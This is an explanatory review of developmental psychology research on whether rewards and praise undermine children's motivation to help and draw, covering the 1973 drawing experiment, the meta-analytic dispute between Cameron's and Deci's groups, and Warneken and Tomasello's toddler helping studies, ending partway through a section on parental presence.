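# How Rewards and Praise Affect Children's Motivation to Help and Share

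## Motives for helping and how experiments test them

Prosocial behavior is voluntary action meant to benefit someone else, such as helping, sharing, donating or comforting. Davidov, Vaish and colleagues note in *The Motivational Foundations of Prosocial Behavior From A Developmental Perspective* that from the second year of life, children often fetch things that another person cannot reach. Adults thank and praise toddlers for helping, and many parents and teachers later add stickers, treats or money. Developmental psychologists want to know how these responses affect children's readiness to help when no praise or reward is offered.

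The question grew out of older work on rewards in general. By 1971, experimenters in the tradition of the behaviorist B. F. Skinner had run hundreds of studies showing that a reward soon after an act makes the act more frequent while the rewards continue, and that the act gradually returns to its old level once they stop. That year, the psychologist Edward Deci reported that college students he had paid to do an interesting activity were afterwards less motivated to do it for nothing. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, describe how other teams soon found the same in high school students and in preschoolers who had enjoyed drawing. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, in which people whose rewards have stopped do an activity less than people who were never rewarded for it.

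Whether helping behaves like drawing is not obvious, partly because children help for reasons that have no counterpart in a drawing session.

### Three reasons to help without a reward

Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, give play and exploration as typical cases, which people do purely for interest and enjoyment. Extrinsic motivation means doing something to obtain or avoid a separate outcome, such as a prize, approval or a punishment. This distinction works well for puzzles but less well for helping, because a helper by definition wants a result outside the activity, which is to make somebody else better off.

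In *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, Hao and Du (2021) gave a helping task to 477 Chinese children aged three to five. An experimenter showed each child a photograph of another child who was sick in the hospital, had nothing to play with and liked a card game. The game's 80 red and green cards were mixed up and needed sorting into two boxes. The experimenter then left the room for two minutes, and the child could sort cards or play with toys. The experimenter told children in the control group only that they could help.

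Three children in that control group might each sort 15 cards for different reasons. Anna enjoys it, perhaps because she likes sorting or because helping someone feels good. Ben feels sorry for the boy in the photograph and wants him to have his game. Carla would much rather play with the toys, but she thinks people ought to help. The experimenter has promised none of them anything, so all three are recorded as unrewarded helpers with a score of 15.

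Only Anna is intrinsically motivated in the strict sense. Ryan and Deci would class Carla's motive as extrinsic because she values the act without enjoying it, although people experience this kind of extrinsic motive as freely chosen. Ben doesn't fit neatly into either category. Researchers on helping often call all such motives "intrinsic", which then means little more than that the child wasn't offered a reward. Hao and Du object to this usage because the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction may not reflect whether a child is thinking of the other person or of himself. Eisenberg (2022) reserves "altruistic" for prosocial acts motivated by concern for the other person or by moral concern, rather than by a wish for rewards or for relief from one's own distress. By that definition, Ben and Carla act altruistically, but Anna may not.

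There is some evidence for each motive in young children, but its quality varies. The best evidence for enjoyment comes from Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*. They asked 134 toddlers, aged roughly 17 to 24 months, to give crackers to a monkey puppet, and had coders rate the children's faces on a scale where 4 is neutral and 5 is a small smile. The average was 5.07 when toddlers gave away one of their own crackers and 5.16 when they passed on one of the experimenter's. It was 4.32 when they received a pile of crackers and 4.21 when they followed a request to give one to themselves, so the pleasure of obeying an adult does not explain the smiles. However, the average was almost as high, at 4.94, when they watched the experimenter feed the puppet. The study shows that toddlers enjoy giving, but since an adult requested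 every gift, it does not quite show that they give because they enjoy it.

To test whether children help out of concern for the other person, psychologists have measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) had two-year-olds watch an adult drop an object and fail to reach it. The children's pupils stayed wide if nobody helped, and narrowed if the child or someone else did. This suggests concern for the adult, because a toddler who wanted credit or company should have been disappointed when someone else helped. *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, a 2017 critique, argues however that the same pattern would appear if toddlers wanted to join an interaction, had simply taken on the adult's goal, or wanted things put in order. In later experiments described by Davidov and colleagues, arousal did not rise when an object fell and nobody needed it, and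 it subsided only when the adult got the right object back. These results make a desire for order an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that toddlers had taken on the adult's goal.

To test whether children help because it is right, Hao and Du told one group, "It is right to help others." These children sorted more cards than the control group at every age, but a sentence about how miserable the sick child was had a larger effect. Children may also take a moral rule from an adult who is about to leave the room as a hint about what the adult wants, so the result is weaker evidence of the children's own moral conviction than it seems.

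Anna, Ben and Carla each act from a single motive, but real children seldom do. Ryan and Deci stress that most intentional acts have several motives at once, and toddlers who "help" fold the laundry may mainly want to be part of what the grown-ups are doing.

### What kind of reward, and for what

"Reward" covers a good deal too, and Deci and colleagues sort the field by three questions.

One distinction is between material and verbal rewards. Material rewards include toys, sweets, money and, in this scheme, certificates. Verbal rewards are positive comments, a loose category that includes both praise and plain feedback. Henderlong and Lepper, in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, define praise as a positive evaluation of someone's products, performances or attributes, and distinguish it from neutral remarks such as "You scored 90%." A child who hears "thank you,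 that's all the red ones" has received feedback but perhaps not praise.

It also matters whether the child knew about the reward beforehand. An expected reward is promised before the act, while an unexpected one comes as a surprise afterwards, so the child cannot have acted to get it. But if an adult hands over a toy each time a toddler picks something up, the toddler may well expect a toy by the third or fourth time, even though nobody has promised one.

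Rewards also differ in what the child must do to earn them. Experimenters have rewarded children for taking part (candy for drawing some pictures), for finishing (a reward for completing a block construction, whatever it looked like), and for doing well (a trophy for doing a good job on a balance board). Some rewards require none of these, as when a child gets candy simply for waiting until the experimenter comes back. In the card task, a sticker could go to every child who sorts any cards, to those who sort all 80, or to those who sort them without a mistake. Hao and Du promised one group stickers for helping, with no standard to meet, so the stickers were an expected material reward for taking part. Another group heard that teachers praise children who help, so the praise was also an expected reward.

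### Information or control

A child may take a sticker as information that they did well or as an attempt to control their behavior. This distinction is central to Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory, which holds that people have psychological needs to feel competent and to feel that they choose what they do. According to the theory, a reward taken as information raises intrinsic motivation by making people feel more competent, while one taken as control lowers it by making them feel less free to choose. Many rewards do some of both, so the two effects work against each other.

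Two experiments that Deci and colleagues review suggest that the wording of praise can affect intrinsic motivation. In one, Ryan (1982) told some participants, "Excellent, you should keep up the good work," and gave others their scores and told them they were well above average. In the other, Pittman and colleagues (1980) told some people that they were doing really well compared with most participants, and told others that they were doing really well and that, if they kept it up, the experimenter would be able to use their data. People who heard a "should", or got a sense that the experimenter was counting on them, showed less intrinsic motivation afterwards than those who heard only how well they had done. The way a material reward is given can matter too. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983) gave the same reward for good performance in either a pressing or a relaxed style, and the pressing style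 reduced later motivation.

The theory therefore makes different predictions for different kinds of reward. An unexpected reward should not harm motivation, because the child was not acting to get it. A reward for taking part puts pressure on the child and gives almost no information about how well the child did. A reward for finishing adds a little more pressure and may give some information if the task took skill. A reward for doing well exerts the most pressure, but it also gives the most information when it marks excellent work, so its effect is hard to predict.

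Neither wording experiment was about helping, so the results do not apply to it straightforwardly. Handing back a dropped crayon takes hardly any skill, so a child can learn little about how well they did from getting a toy for it. If the theory is right, prizes for simple acts of help should be more controlling than informative, however kindly the adult means them.

### The test phase

In Hao and Du's experiment, children who expected stickers or praise sorted more cards than the control group. But the experimenters counted the cards while the children still expected these rewards, so the count cannot separate the wish for a sticker from the child's other motives. It also cannot show what the child will do later, when there are no stickers.

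To test how rewards affect children's motivation, experimenters randomly assign children to two groups. In the treatment phase, one group gets rewards for an activity and the other does the same activity without them. In the test phase, experimenters offer neither group a reward, let the children choose whether to continue, and record how much each child does. Henderlong and Lepper recommend running the test phase later and in a different place, so that children are not still expecting praise or a prize.

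People are most tempted to leave out the never-rewarded group. Suppose 40 children, 20 in each group, each have ten chances to help in each phase. The table shows three invented results, each given as the average number of times a child helps.

| | Rewarded group: before, during, test phase | Never-rewarded group: before, during, test phase | Gap in test phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old level | 6, 9, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
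| Everyone loses interest | 6, 9, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 0 |
| Undermining | 6, 9, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | −2 |

In every row the rewarded children help less once the rewards stop. In the top row they return to their starting level, which is what Skinner's followers would expect and not a sign of harm. In the middle row they fall below that level, but children who never received a reward decline just as much, presumably because the game has become dull. Only in the bottom row have the rewards themselves reduced the children's willingness to help. The rewarded group's figures are identical in the last two rows, so telling boredom from undermining requires a comparison with unrewarded children.

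Researchers also need a comparison group when praise or rewards appear to increase motivation. Fourth-graders whom Sarafino and colleagues (1982) praised for inventing funny endings to riddles later chose more riddles than they had at the start. As Henderlong and Lepper point out, the study had no unpraised group, so the children may have come to like riddles more regardless of the praise. The groups should also differ only in what is being tested. If the rewarded children hear "well done" when they get a toy, the other group should hear it too. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the toy or the remark made the difference.

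Even a well-designed experiment cannot show whether a reward undermines helping if children barely help to begin with. Researchers also record only behavior in the test phase, so a drop from six helpful acts to four could mean less enjoyment, less sympathy or a weaker sense of duty.

### How big is the difference?

A gap of two acts out of ten is hard to compare with, say, a gap of 40 seconds spent drawing. Researchers therefore convert such gaps into an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual children scatter around their group's average. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula, which pools the scatter of both groups:

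*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here M is a group's average, n its number of children and SD its standard deviation. Deci and colleagues subtract the comparison group's average from the rewarded group's, so a negative *d* means undermining. If both groups in the bottom row of the table have a standard deviation of 2.5, then *d* = (4 − 6) / 2.5 = −0.8. If the children varied more, with a standard deviation of 5, the same difference of two acts would give a *d* of −0.4.

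By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whether positive or negative. Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a small effect can have large consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.8 means that when one child is drawn at random from each group, the never-rewarded child will be more helpful than the rewarded child about 71 times in 100.

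The estimate is also rough because each group had only 20 children. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −1.4 (a very large effect) to about −0.2 (a small one).

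## Preschoolers rewarded for drawing, and the dispute over the result

*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973) describes the best-known experiment on rewards and young children. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 children aged three to five at a nursery school on the Stanford University campus. They wanted to know whether promising a prize for drawing would make children who already liked drawing less keen on it.

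To find children who already liked drawing, the researchers put felt-tip pens and paper in the classroom during free play, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how long each child drew. The researchers kept only those who drew the most. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a later review, reports that this was about half of the children.

Each child then went with an adult to another room to draw for about six minutes. The researchers had randomly assigned the children to three groups. In the expected-award group, the adult showed the child a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon, and asked whether the child would like to win one by drawing. Children in the unexpected-award group got the same kind of certificate after they finished, but heard nothing about it beforehand. Children in the no-award group got no certificate. Judges who did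 not know which group each child was in rated the expected-award group's pictures lower than the others. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom. Nobody mentioned awards, and the observers again timed the drawing.

Children who had drawn for the certificate later spent 8.6 percent of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7 percent in the no-award group and 18.1 percent in the unexpected-award group. They also drew less than they had earlier, while the other two groups had hardly changed.

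Children in the unexpected-award group received the same gold star and ribbon, so getting a prize cannot explain the drop in the expected-award group. Only the expected-award group had drawn in order to get it. The selection of keen drawers cannot explain the result either. People picked for an unusually high score tend to score closer to average the next time, but that should have lowered all three groups equally. Still, this was a single activity at one university nursery, with 15 to 18 children in each group, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the direction of the difference.

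### The overjustification hypothesis

Lepper and his colleagues had predicted the result from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem had proposed a few years earlier. Bem argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it.

If a girl draws without being asked or offered anything, the obvious explanation is that she likes drawing, and that is what she concludes. If an adult has promised her a certificate, the certificate alone could explain why she is drawing. People tend to give less weight to an inner reason when they can see a sufficient outside one, so she decides that she is drawing at least partly for the certificate. The effect is called "overjustification" because her drawing now has more justification than it needs. When the pens come back without a certificate, she no longer has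 that reason to draw, and she plays with something else.

The hypothesis explains why the surprise award did no harm. It also implies that rewards should undermine interest only in children who had some to begin with. But it requires a four-year-old to do a fair amount of reasoning, and the experimenters recorded how long and how well the children drew, not what they thought about their own motives. Psychologists have since proposed rival explanations, some of which don't require such reasoning.

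One explanation is Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory, which distinguishes rewards that inform from rewards that control. On this account, a girl rewarded for drawing loses interest because she no longer feels that the drawing is her own idea. Deci and Ryan call this a shift in the "perceived locus of causality", in which people come to see the cause of their action as outside themselves rather than inside. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) also apply the theory to deadlines, competition, evaluation and goals set by someone else, all of which can make people feel pushed.

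Both explanations fit the 1973 result, but their predictions differ more clearly for praise and for rewards given for excellent work. If all that matters is whether the child can see an outside reason for drawing, a prize for drawing well should be about as damaging as a prize for drawing at all. Under cognitive evaluation theory, a prize for drawing well could help, because it also tells the child that she is good at it. By the early 1990s, researchers had run enough experiments to compare these kinds of reward.

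### Two readings of the same experiments

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta published the first large-scale meta-analysis of research on rewards and intrinsic motivation. They converted the results of about 100 experiments into effect sizes and averaged them. They concluded that rewards do not, on the whole, reduce intrinsic motivation, and that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems.

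Cameron and Pierce did find one exception, which they describe in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) as a material reward promised without regard to how well the person does. A pupil given such a reward would still like the work as much as other pupils did, but might spend slightly less free time on it once the rewards stopped. They argued that teachers could avoid even this by rewarding pupils for solving problems, finishing work or reaching a set standard. The same year, Eisenberger and Cameron told a wider audience of psychologists in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* that the harm occurs only under restricted, easily avoided conditions.

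Three groups of critics, including Lepper's and Deci's, objected. Lepper and colleagues thought it meaningless to ask about the effect of rewards in general. Cameron and Pierce answered that teachers do ask that question, and that textbooks and even the journal *Nature* had printed the unqualified claim that rewards spoil enjoyable activities. Their complaint about the textbooks was fair, but an overall average is a poor way to correct them, because it depends on which experiments psychologists happen to have run. Suppose the true effect is −0.40 for prizes and +0.33 for praise. The average is then −0.33 if nine experiments in ten use prizes, but almost zero if half of them do.

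In 1999, Deci and colleagues published their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They analyzed different types of reward separately, and did the same for two measures of motivation. In 101 experiments, researchers recorded what people did when they were free to choose, as in the drawing study. In 84, researchers asked people how interesting they found the task. Many experiments used both measures.

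The table gives the average effects on free-choice behavior. The second column comes from *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a Finnish doctoral thesis that repeated the analysis with 142 laboratory experiments.

| Type of reward | Deci and colleagues, *d* | Lehtivuori, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Material rewards, all kinds | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Unexpected material reward | 0.01 | −0.04 |
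| Expected, not tied to the task | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Expected, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback, including praise | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In both columns, the figures for unexpected rewards and for rewards not tied to the task are too close to zero to count as effects. Leaving out one experiment with an extreme result changes the figure for finishing from −0.36 to −0.44.

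Rewards for taking part reduced children's motivation by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for college students. At that size of effect, a never-rewarded child picked at random would spend more time on the activity than a rewarded one about 62 times in 100. The widely quoted benefit of praise in this research is mostly a benefit to college students. Positive feedback raised their motivation by 0.43 standard deviations but children's by only 0.11, and with just seven experiments on children, the true effect on them could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.34.

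The harm from material rewards persisted in children, with average effects between −0.40 and −0.53 whether experimenters ran the test phase immediately, a few days later or at least a week later.

Rewards changed what people said about the task much less than how they behaved. Material rewards lowered self-reported interest by only 0.07, and the effect of rewards for doing well was not statistically reliable. These results make it harder to treat free-choice behavior as a direct measure of enjoyment. A child may draw less because drawing has become less fun, but she may also like it as much as ever and now expect a reward for it.

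### How well cognitive evaluation theory did

The results fit the theory fairly well. Rewards for taking part reduced motivation considerably, and unexpected rewards did not reduce it. Rewards for doing well are a weaker test because, under the theory, they can lower motivation by feeling controlling or raise it by giving people information about how well they did. Almost any average effect would fit some mixture of the two. Experiments that vary only the control or only the information provide stronger evidence.

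Five of the studies compared informative praise with controlling praise. Informative praise raised free-choice motivation by 0.66, while controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. Five studies are a small base, and the interval for controlling praise runs from −0.82 to −0.07. Still, this gap is hard to explain if all that matters is whether people receive something pleasant. Cameron and Pierce had declined to analyze the difference in 1994, saying that only one or two studies had looked at it and most lacked a group that got no feedback. They also pointed out that Tang and Hall (1995), in *The overjustification effect*, had found no significant effect of either kind of praise in a meta-analysis of 50 experiments.

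The effect of rewards for doing well also depended on how well people were told they had done. When everyone got the full reward and the comparison group heard nothing about its performance, the average effect was a modest −0.15. When some people got less than the full reward, it was −0.88, the largest in the meta-analysis, though it came from only six experiments. Part of that harm presumably comes from learning that one did badly. In three experiments where the unrewarded group was also told it had done badly, the reward made no reliable difference.

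These figures matter for the advice to reward pupils for good work. In most experiments of this kind, researchers treat every participant as a success, but when a teacher gives prizes to the top fifth of the class, the other four-fifths get no prize and a fairly clear message about their ability.

### Dull tasks, pooled groups and an unfriendly experimenter

One reason two teams reached opposite conclusions from much the same literature is that Cameron and Pierce combined interesting tasks with dull ones. In eleven experiments that included both and measured free-choice behavior, material rewards had an effect of −0.68 on the interesting tasks and 0.18 on the dull ones. A simple average is −0.25, which is far from the effect on either kind of task.

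Deci and colleagues stressed that dull tasks should be excluded, and in principle they were right, since nobody had claimed that rewards could destroy an interest that did not exist. But when they put the dull tasks back into their own analysis, every undermining effect on free-choice behavior remained, so much of the disagreement must come from other decisions.

Several of these concerned which groups to combine. In a 1978 experiment by Dollinger and Thelen, three groups of children received material rewards and a fourth received verbal ones. Cameron and Pierce merged all four, so any harm from the prizes and any benefit from the praise would partly cancel out. They also merged experiments in which everyone won the top prize with those in which some people won less. They excluded about 20 percent of all effects as outliers (results too far from the rest), while Deci and colleagues excluded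 about 4 percent. Dropping extreme results is defensible when they are flukes, but less so when they come from a different kind of reward, because they may then be what the analysis should explain.

The choice of comparison group could matter just as much. A 1976 experiment by Anderson and colleagues had several unrewarded groups of young children. In one, the experimenter was alone in the room with each child but avoided eye contact and ignored the child's attempts to talk. The experimenters called this uncomfortable, even painful, and those children later showed much less interest in the activity than any other group. Cameron and Pierce used this group as the comparison, which was bound to make the rewarded children look well motivated.

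Cameron and Pierce had also counted some measurements taken while the rewards were still on offer, which cannot show what happens after the rewards stop. Deci and colleagues have the stronger argument on these points, at least if the question is whether interest lasts after rewards end. But they had a stake in the result because they were testing their own theory, and they too had to decide how to classify dozens of ambiguous procedures. For example, one experimenter told people they could win up to two dollars depending on how fast they assembled puzzles correctly. Cameron and Pierce had classified this as a reward for finishing, while Deci and colleagues classified it as a reward for doing well.

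### The 2001 reply

In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reanalyzed the experiments, this time separating tasks of high and low interest. They still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general. On interesting tasks, though, they found that material rewards had a negative effect when people expected them and when the rewards had little to do with how well people performed. The Good Player certificate was this kind of reward, so both camps now accepted the type of result that Lepper and his colleagues had reported in 1973.

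Cameron and colleagues continued to disagree with Deci and colleagues about rewards for good performance. Cameron's group found that these rewards either raised intrinsic motivation or left it unchanged, whereas Deci's group had found an average drop of 0.28. The two groups also disagreed about dull tasks. Cameron's group found that rewards increased later free-choice activity, while Deci's group had found an increase of 0.18 that was not statistically reliable.

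Neither side conceded much in its replies. In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) granted their critics one new and reliable finding, based on six experiments. When people know that someone will judge their work by high standards, those who get a reward end up more motivated than those who do not. This suggests that a reward can ease the discomfort of being judged, but it does not show that rewards are good for motivation in a relaxed setting. Later, in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) said that a fourth meta-analysis from Cameron's group appeared to repeat the errors of the first three.

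### Newer evidence

Two decades later, Lehtivuori's figures for free-choice behavior were close to those of Deci and colleagues in almost every row of the table. This makes arithmetic errors less likely, but it is not independent confirmation, because Lehtivuori followed their method step by step and many of the experiments are the same. He also included only published articles, so if researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish, his averages will be somewhat too large.

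The thesis gives Cameron's side some support on self-reported interest. Rewards for doing well slightly increased how much people said they liked the task (*d* = 0.11), and rewards for taking part were the only kind that reduced it (*d* = −0.16). So whether a prize for good work appears harmful depends partly on whether researchers measure people's behavior or their self-reported interest.

The effect may not occur in every child. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on reward-based therapy for autism and related conditions, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero. Therapists who use rewards with these children have less reason to worry about undermining their motivation than the general averages suggest, although opposite responses in different children can also average to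 zero.

A more basic weakness is that most of the evidence is old. Psychologists now put the most trust in preregistered replications, in which researchers repeat a study after publicly committing to a method and an analysis. There seems to be no such replication of the 1973 drawing experiment. The closest is of a study of adults giving to charity, Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017), which reported that incentives can put people off donating. A team led by Holzmeister successfully replicated it in 2024. That makes the general idea more credible, but adults donating online are very different from preschoolers drawing with felt-tip pens. The case for undermining in young children still rests on the agreement among many small experiments, and a large modern experiment would be more informative than another meta-analysis.

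### Can a reward start an interest?

All of this concerns people who already like what they are doing, but teachers more often use stickers when children do not already like the activity. In 2025, Bardach and Murayama argued in *The role of rewards in motivation* that both camps could be right, because a reward may have different effects at different stages.

Bardach and Murayama start from the idea that learning something new is itself rewarding. A boy with no interest in the Romans might play a history game to collect its badges, enjoy learning something along the way, and want to find out more. With each new fact, he notices more gaps in his knowledge, sees more value in the subject and finds the next fact easier to understand. Before long he may be reading about the Romans without any badges. They call this a "motivation transformation". Once it is under way, however, more badges could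 interrupt it, putting the boy in the same position as the children who liked drawing.

This is an attractive way to reconcile the findings, and it fits the contrast between interesting and dull tasks. But the proposal comes from a narrative review, and Bardach and Murayama call for more research to test it. Some of the evidence they cite doesn't show whether rewards create lasting interest. In one study, for example, high-school students who got snacks and colored pens during an assignment persisted longer with their schoolwork. The older experiments on dull tasks don't settle the question either. Most reward experiments are short, and interest in a subject presumably takes longer to develop.

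It is also unclear what the equivalent would be for helping, since a child who picks up a dropped crayon learns little that would make picking up the next one more interesting. The same difficulty affects nearly all of this research. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all the experiments in the large meta-analyses measured how long people kept at simple tasks such as solving puzzles or drawing pictures.

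Children draw mainly for their own amusement, but a child who sorts cards for a sick boy may find the sorting tedious and still want him to have his game. If the effect of a reward depends on how much a child enjoys the activity, tedious help should be safe to reward, because there is little enjoyment to undermine. But a sticker could do harm even when the task is boring if the effect depends on whether the child feels she is acting for her own reasons. The drawing experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers had to reward children for helping and then see what they did when the rewards stopped.

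## Toddlers given a toy for picking up dropped objects

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested how toy rewards affected helping in 36 German toddlers. Earlier evidence that rewards undermine helping came only from schoolchildren, who had had years to get used to adults' rewards.

Each toddler's parent stayed in the laboratory room but did not join in. One experimenter showed the child a "jingle machine", a box that chimed when a toy cube slid into it through a clear tube. Another experimenter then worked at a desk and kept dropping things, such as a pen or a paper ball, where she could not reach them. Each time, she stretched across the desk and made sounds of effort, looking only at the object for the first 15 seconds. If the child did not bring it, she spent another 15 seconds naming it and looking back and forth between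 it and the child.

The researchers randomly assigned the toddlers to three groups. In the toy group, the experimenter held out a cube while reaching for the dropped object and gave the child the cube in exchange for it, saying, "For this, you get a cube." In the praise group, she thanked the child by name and said, "that's really nice!" In the no-response group, she took the object and went on working without speaking. Each child had up to 12 chances to help and moved on to the test phase after helping five times. Twelve children in each group reached the test phase.

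In the test phase, the same experimenter dropped different objects, nine times in all, and no child got a toy, thanks or praise for helping. Because nearly every child had helped in a pilot version, the researchers also made helping less convenient in this phase by putting a musical toy with lights and buttons in the far corner of the room. In about three-quarters of the trials, children were playing with it when the object fell.

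| Response to earlier help | Trials with help in the test phase | Average out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% | 4.8 |
| Thanks and praise | 81% | 7.3 |
| No response | 89% | 8.0 |

Warneken and Tomasello checked whether these differences could be due to chance by calculating an *F* statistic, which compares the variation between the group averages with the variation among children in the same group. If the responses made no difference, *F* should be around 1. The result was *F*(2, 33) = 5.66, where the numbers in brackets depend on the number of groups and children. Chance alone would produce a value that high in fewer than one experiment in 100. The toy group helped reliably less than the praise and no-response groups, which did not reliably differ from each other.

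Most of the rewarded toddlers still helped some of the time, and only two children, both from the toy group, stopped altogether. While the cubes were on offer, they had made no visible difference to how readily toddlers helped. Toddlers in the toy group took an average of 6.2 trials to help five times, and those in the no-response group took 6.1.

### A large effect in small groups

The averages and the *F* value imply that children's scores had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. That makes *d* roughly −1.3 for the toy group compared with the no-response group, about three times the average effect that Deci and colleagues found when experimenters rewarded children for taking part in an activity. With 12 children in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −2.2 to −0.4.

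The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. If the true effect were −0.43, the average for children in that meta-analysis, an experiment this small would detect it only about one time in six, and only when chance made it look about twice as large as it was.

A study of toddlers' happiness held up only partly when it was repeated with a larger sample. In the original, *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, 20 toddlers looked much happier giving away one of their own treats than receiving treats (*d* = 1.35). When Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with 134 toddlers, the difference shrank to 0.98 but was still large. The original toddlers had also seemed happier giving away their own treats than passing on the experimenter's (*d* = 0.46), but that difference disappeared in the larger study.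 The harm from the cubes might likewise prove real but smaller, or it might not hold up at all.

The 36 toddlers were also unusually willing to help. Another 18 came to the laboratory but never reached the test phase. Eight would not leave their parents, five moved around freely but never helped, and five helped between one and four times. Leaving them out probably did not distort the comparison, because 13 of them dropped out before the experimenter had responded to any help, and the other five came from all three groups. But the result applies only to toddlers who help readily, just as the drawing experiment applied only to children who liked drawing. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a reward might benefit a child who is shy or seldom helps, but their experiment could not test this.

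The short delay is a more serious problem. Henderlong and Lepper recommend testing later and in a different place, but this test phase came straight after the rewards, with the same woman at the same desk having the same kind of accident. A toddler who has just received five cubes from someone may be waiting for a sixth, or be frustrated that it has not come. The experiment cannot show whether rewarded toddlers would have been less helpful to someone else, such as a parent, the next day.

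The effect of the toy is also hard to separate from the effect of how the experimenter gave it. The experimenter said "For this, you get a cube," which presents the exchange as a trade. Parents who give a treat usually say thank you as well, but no toddler in the experiment received both a toy and thanks.

Hao and Du think timing matters too. In an earlier experiment by Guttmann and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to help after an adult promised them a reward. Hao and Du believe the toddlers, by contrast, became less helpful because their reward came after the act, which led them to think they had helped in order to get it. But the experimenter held out each cube before the toddler did anything, so the toddlers expected a reward too. A simpler explanation is that Guttmann's team measured helping while the reward was still on offer, whereas Warneken and Tomasello measured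 it after the rewards had stopped.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a large group of toddlers. Hao and Du cite a similar result for rewarded sharing in three-year-olds, but the closest attempt at a replication is a Colombian undergraduate thesis. Zapata Ramírez (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, tested 51 four-year-olds at five children's centers in Medellín, using play money instead of cubes as the reward. All 18 rewarded children helped in all nine unrewarded trials, as did 13 of the 14 praised children who reached the test phase and 15 of the 16 children who had received no response.

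Nearly every child got the top score, so a small difference between groups could not have shown up. A fall to five trials out of nine would have been obvious, though, so the thesis is evidence that play money does not have an effect that large on four-year-olds doing such an easy task. It does not settle whether the result for toddlers holds, because four-year-olds have had much more practice at helping, and play money may have been less exciting than a cube for the jingle machine.

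### From an existing motive to an inborn one

Warneken and Tomasello argue that a reward can only undermine a motive that already exists, so toddlers who help less after a reward must have had some other reason to help. They also think that very young children have had few chances to learn that helping brings rewards. They conclude from their experiment that children have a natural predisposition to help, which adults can encourage or impede but do not create. Warneken (2015) adds in *Precocious Prosociality* that natural selection may have favored children who started helping early, because children's work in traditional societies contributes to the family's food and other basic needs.

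The experiment supports the claim that toddlers have their own motive to help. In the no-response group, the experimenter ignored five acts of help in a row, yet the toddlers then left a musical toy to help her eight times out of nine. This is very hard to explain if young children help only for concrete rewards, as some older theories held.

An undermining effect shows that a child already had a reason to do something, but not what the reason was or where it came from, so it doesn't establish that the motive is inborn. The preschoolers in the 1973 experiment lost interest in felt-tip pens, though nobody thinks children are born with that interest. A toddler who enjoys handing things to a friendly adult would also behave in the same way as one who is worried about the adult's dropped pen.

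The idea that toddlers have had little chance to learn is also doubtful. In *Prevalence and characteristics of infants prosocial helping*, a study of American infants from varied backgrounds, more than 80 percent of 12-month-olds helped an experimenter get something that was out of reach. Many 20-month-olds have therefore been helping for most of a year, and their parents have been responding to it throughout.

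In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) asked 528 American parents why their children, aged one to four, liked to join in with chores. Parents of one- and two-year-olds chose "I praise them when they help" more often than any other reason. Parents may be wrong about their children's motives, but they presumably know whether they praise them. About three-quarters also said that the help was sometimes unhelpful, such as when a child took things back out of the trash, so parents evidently praise toddlers for a lot of help that isn't useful.

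### Helping when nobody is watching

If toddlers help mainly for approval, they should help less when nobody is there to approve. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) tested this in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*. They chose two-year-olds because younger children would not stay in the room without a parent. In the treatment phase, a parent either encouraged the child to help, watched silently or waited behind a curtain. In the test phase, all the parents stayed out of sight, and the children had a ball pool, a toy tractor and a rocking car to play with. Children whose parents had encouraged them helped in 84 percent of trials, compared with 89 percent for those whose parents had watched silently and 92 percent for those whose parents had waited behind the curtain.

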